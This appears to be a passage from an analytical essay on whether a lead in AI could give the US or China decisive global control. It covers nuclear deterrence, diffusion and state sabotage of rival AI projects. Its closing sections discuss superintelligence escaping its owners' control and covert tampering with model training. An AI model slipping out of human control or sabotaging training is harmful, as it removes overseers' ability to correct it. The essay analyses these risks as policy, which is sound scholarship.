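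Armed forces also have to adopt what researchers invent. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, says the American military can take more than 12 months to certify an AI model for its most sensitive networks. He cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. That delay was longer than the American lead over China. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that a government could start using a new model's military abilities within weeks. This is plausible for software that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, but much less so for anything a factory has to build.

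A lead in AI would probably matter soonest in cyberattacks. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole access could have exploited such bugs instead. But Graylin points to tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well, so any monopoly on this ability was brief.

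The economic argument also depends on how long rivals stay behind. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible for the leader. After ten years at 30%, an economy would be about ten times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 3%. But that gap would open only if the slower country failed to copy the faster one for all ten years. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI companies can keep customers for long even now, since users switch easily between models and the rankings change every month.

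A decisive advantage over China would also have to overcome its nuclear weapons, a problem the coalition did not have with Iraq. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. Even a very effective attack might not be enough. If a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, six are left. If missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 47%.

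The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that hackers could reach. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would find a new way to defeat a deterrent, but a president would need great confidence in the method before relying on it, and only a war could fully test it.

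### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was one fairly close test of the last step in the argument. It lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union established communist governments across much of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. The United States beat the blockade by flying in food and coal. In China, the communists came close to winning a civil war against a government that Washington supported.

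The American nuclear monopoly brought so little control partly because the arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe despite them. A threat to destroy cities was also hard to believe in a dispute over who governed Prague. The bombs may well have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but preventing an invasion takes much less power than controlling another government.

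The United States could have tried to make its monopoly on nuclear weapons permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI weapons would last only if the winner took measures of this kind, by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. American leaders took no such measures in the 1940s, and spies helped the Soviet Union build a bomb years earlier than American intelligence had thought likely.

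The American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is strong evidence that being first does not automatically bring control, but weaker evidence about what a government could do with better tools and fewer scruples. Superintelligence might give its owner options that the atomic bomb did not, such as disabling an enemy's weapons without killing millions of people, and a government might be more willing to use them. It might also design the factories to produce weapons in large numbers.

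### Diffusion and the contests within the contest

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power slowly and favour the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, whether or not it invented them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the United States training far more people who could use machine tools across many industries.

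If AI follows this pattern, a country a few months behind can remain competitive, and the contest will last for decades. Putin moved towards this view in his 2026 revision. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his theory does not necessarily favour China. Dan Wang is less sure, and warns in the Lowy Institute article that China might do better than the United States once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

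Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks neither the United States nor China will win the AI race outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he expects an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, in which the United States leads in the best models and in compute, while China leads in cheap models for the rest of the world and in robots, factories and other physical uses. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five contests, including one to use AI in the economy and another to use it in national security.

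Kahl thought the split had become more likely because Trump had just allowed sales of the H200 chip to China. Washington has since tightened its rules and Nvidia has stopped those shipments, so this part of his forecast now looks weaker. The rest of his forecast does not depend on those sales, because China's lead in industrial robots never came from having the best chips.

Graylin sorts the possible contests into four types. A simple race has a finish line and one winner, and an arms race depends on secrecy and denying technology to the other side. In an innovation race, many competitors gain over many rounds, while a platform race has no end and rewards whoever gets the most people to build on its products. He thinks Washington is investing in the first two while China does better in the others. The types usefully describe what each country emphasises, but they overlap, since American companies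 also sell worldwide. Most test results also put China further behind than the two or three months Graylin claims.

Supporters of the decisive-advantage argument reply that superintelligence would not follow the historical pattern. People had to invent the electric motor, persuade factory owners to buy it and train engineers to install it. A superintelligence might do all such work itself, with robots supplying the labour, so the decades that Ding describes could shrink to a few years. The benefits could also go to its owner alone. Aschenbrenner accepts that a country can fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks superintelligence would affect every kind of weapon at once.

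The reply is reasonable, and the critics partly accept it. Arbel and Tokson, who call the race unreal, also say that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They object that building it before anyone knows how to make it safe would be reckless. But the argument then depends on superintelligence, which does not exist. AI as it was in 2026, with rivals months behind and many models free to download, gives no country anything close to control of the world. A sudden jump to superintelligence, kept secret and strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, might do so, but nobody can judge from past technologies how likely that is.

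### Sabotage by rivals

A state that expected a rival's lead in AI to bring control of the world would have good reason to act before that happened. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them a monopoly on power. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Schmidt and Wang had earlier urged the United States to win the contest with China.

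"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying, and might then bribe an employee to tamper with a model or have hackers covertly disrupt its training. Because training runs often go wrong anyway, the victim might not notice the sabotage. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and finally fire missiles at the building. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

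*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but says that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. Monitoring is hard because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. A state may therefore wait too long for clear evidence, or act on weak evidence and attack a data centre that is running something harmless, such as a shopping assistant.

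*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that if AI companies became good at resisting hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left, and a peace that depended on each side's readiness to bomb the other's data centres would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think this could change if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively.

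Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. Allied saboteurs damaged Germany's during the Second World War, and a cyberattack later destroyed Iranian centrifuges, though Iran went on enriching uranium. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States seem fairly willing to sabotage a weaker country or one they are already fighting, but much less willing to attack a strong one in peacetime. Sabotage would probably slow a bid for dominance and make it more dangerous, but states cannot count on it to stop one.

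### Control over the winner's own AI

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. Rivals will then keep up if their spies can get into the leader's project, and if not, they have a reason to attack before the leader finishes. In one war game they cite, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

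Even an undisturbed project might produce an AI its owner could not control. An AI able to defeat every army in the world would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. To bring a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve very fast, leaving little time to check whether safety methods that worked on one version still worked on the next. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues think it "highly likely" if AI research runs at full speed without human involvement. They contrast this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

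A government might accept these dangers and still race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% risk that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. But the choice would reverse if an agreement that both sides could check brought the risk of China building one below 10%, which is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification.

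Aschenbrenner does not believe such an agreement would hold, because governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a few months' head start might be decisive, and each would be tempted to break it. He would prefer the United States to have a long lead and use part of it for safety work, which is also how a lead reduces risk in the racing model. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects this strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that racing to AGI with a coalition of democracies would harm American security.

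The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who want superintelligence because it would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who expects gradual progress and wants the United States to stay a year ahead. In that case, both the danger of losing control and the advantage of leading are smaller.

If a project did succeed, it would still be unclear who had won. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between the superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. The people in charge of a superintelligence, whether company executives or a few officials, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this could make a coup much easier and might end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend. Amodei, who shares some of this worry, writes that neither governments nor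 companies can safely have full control of such AI, and suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch". A government that believed it was months from losing a race would have a strong reason to delay this safeguard.
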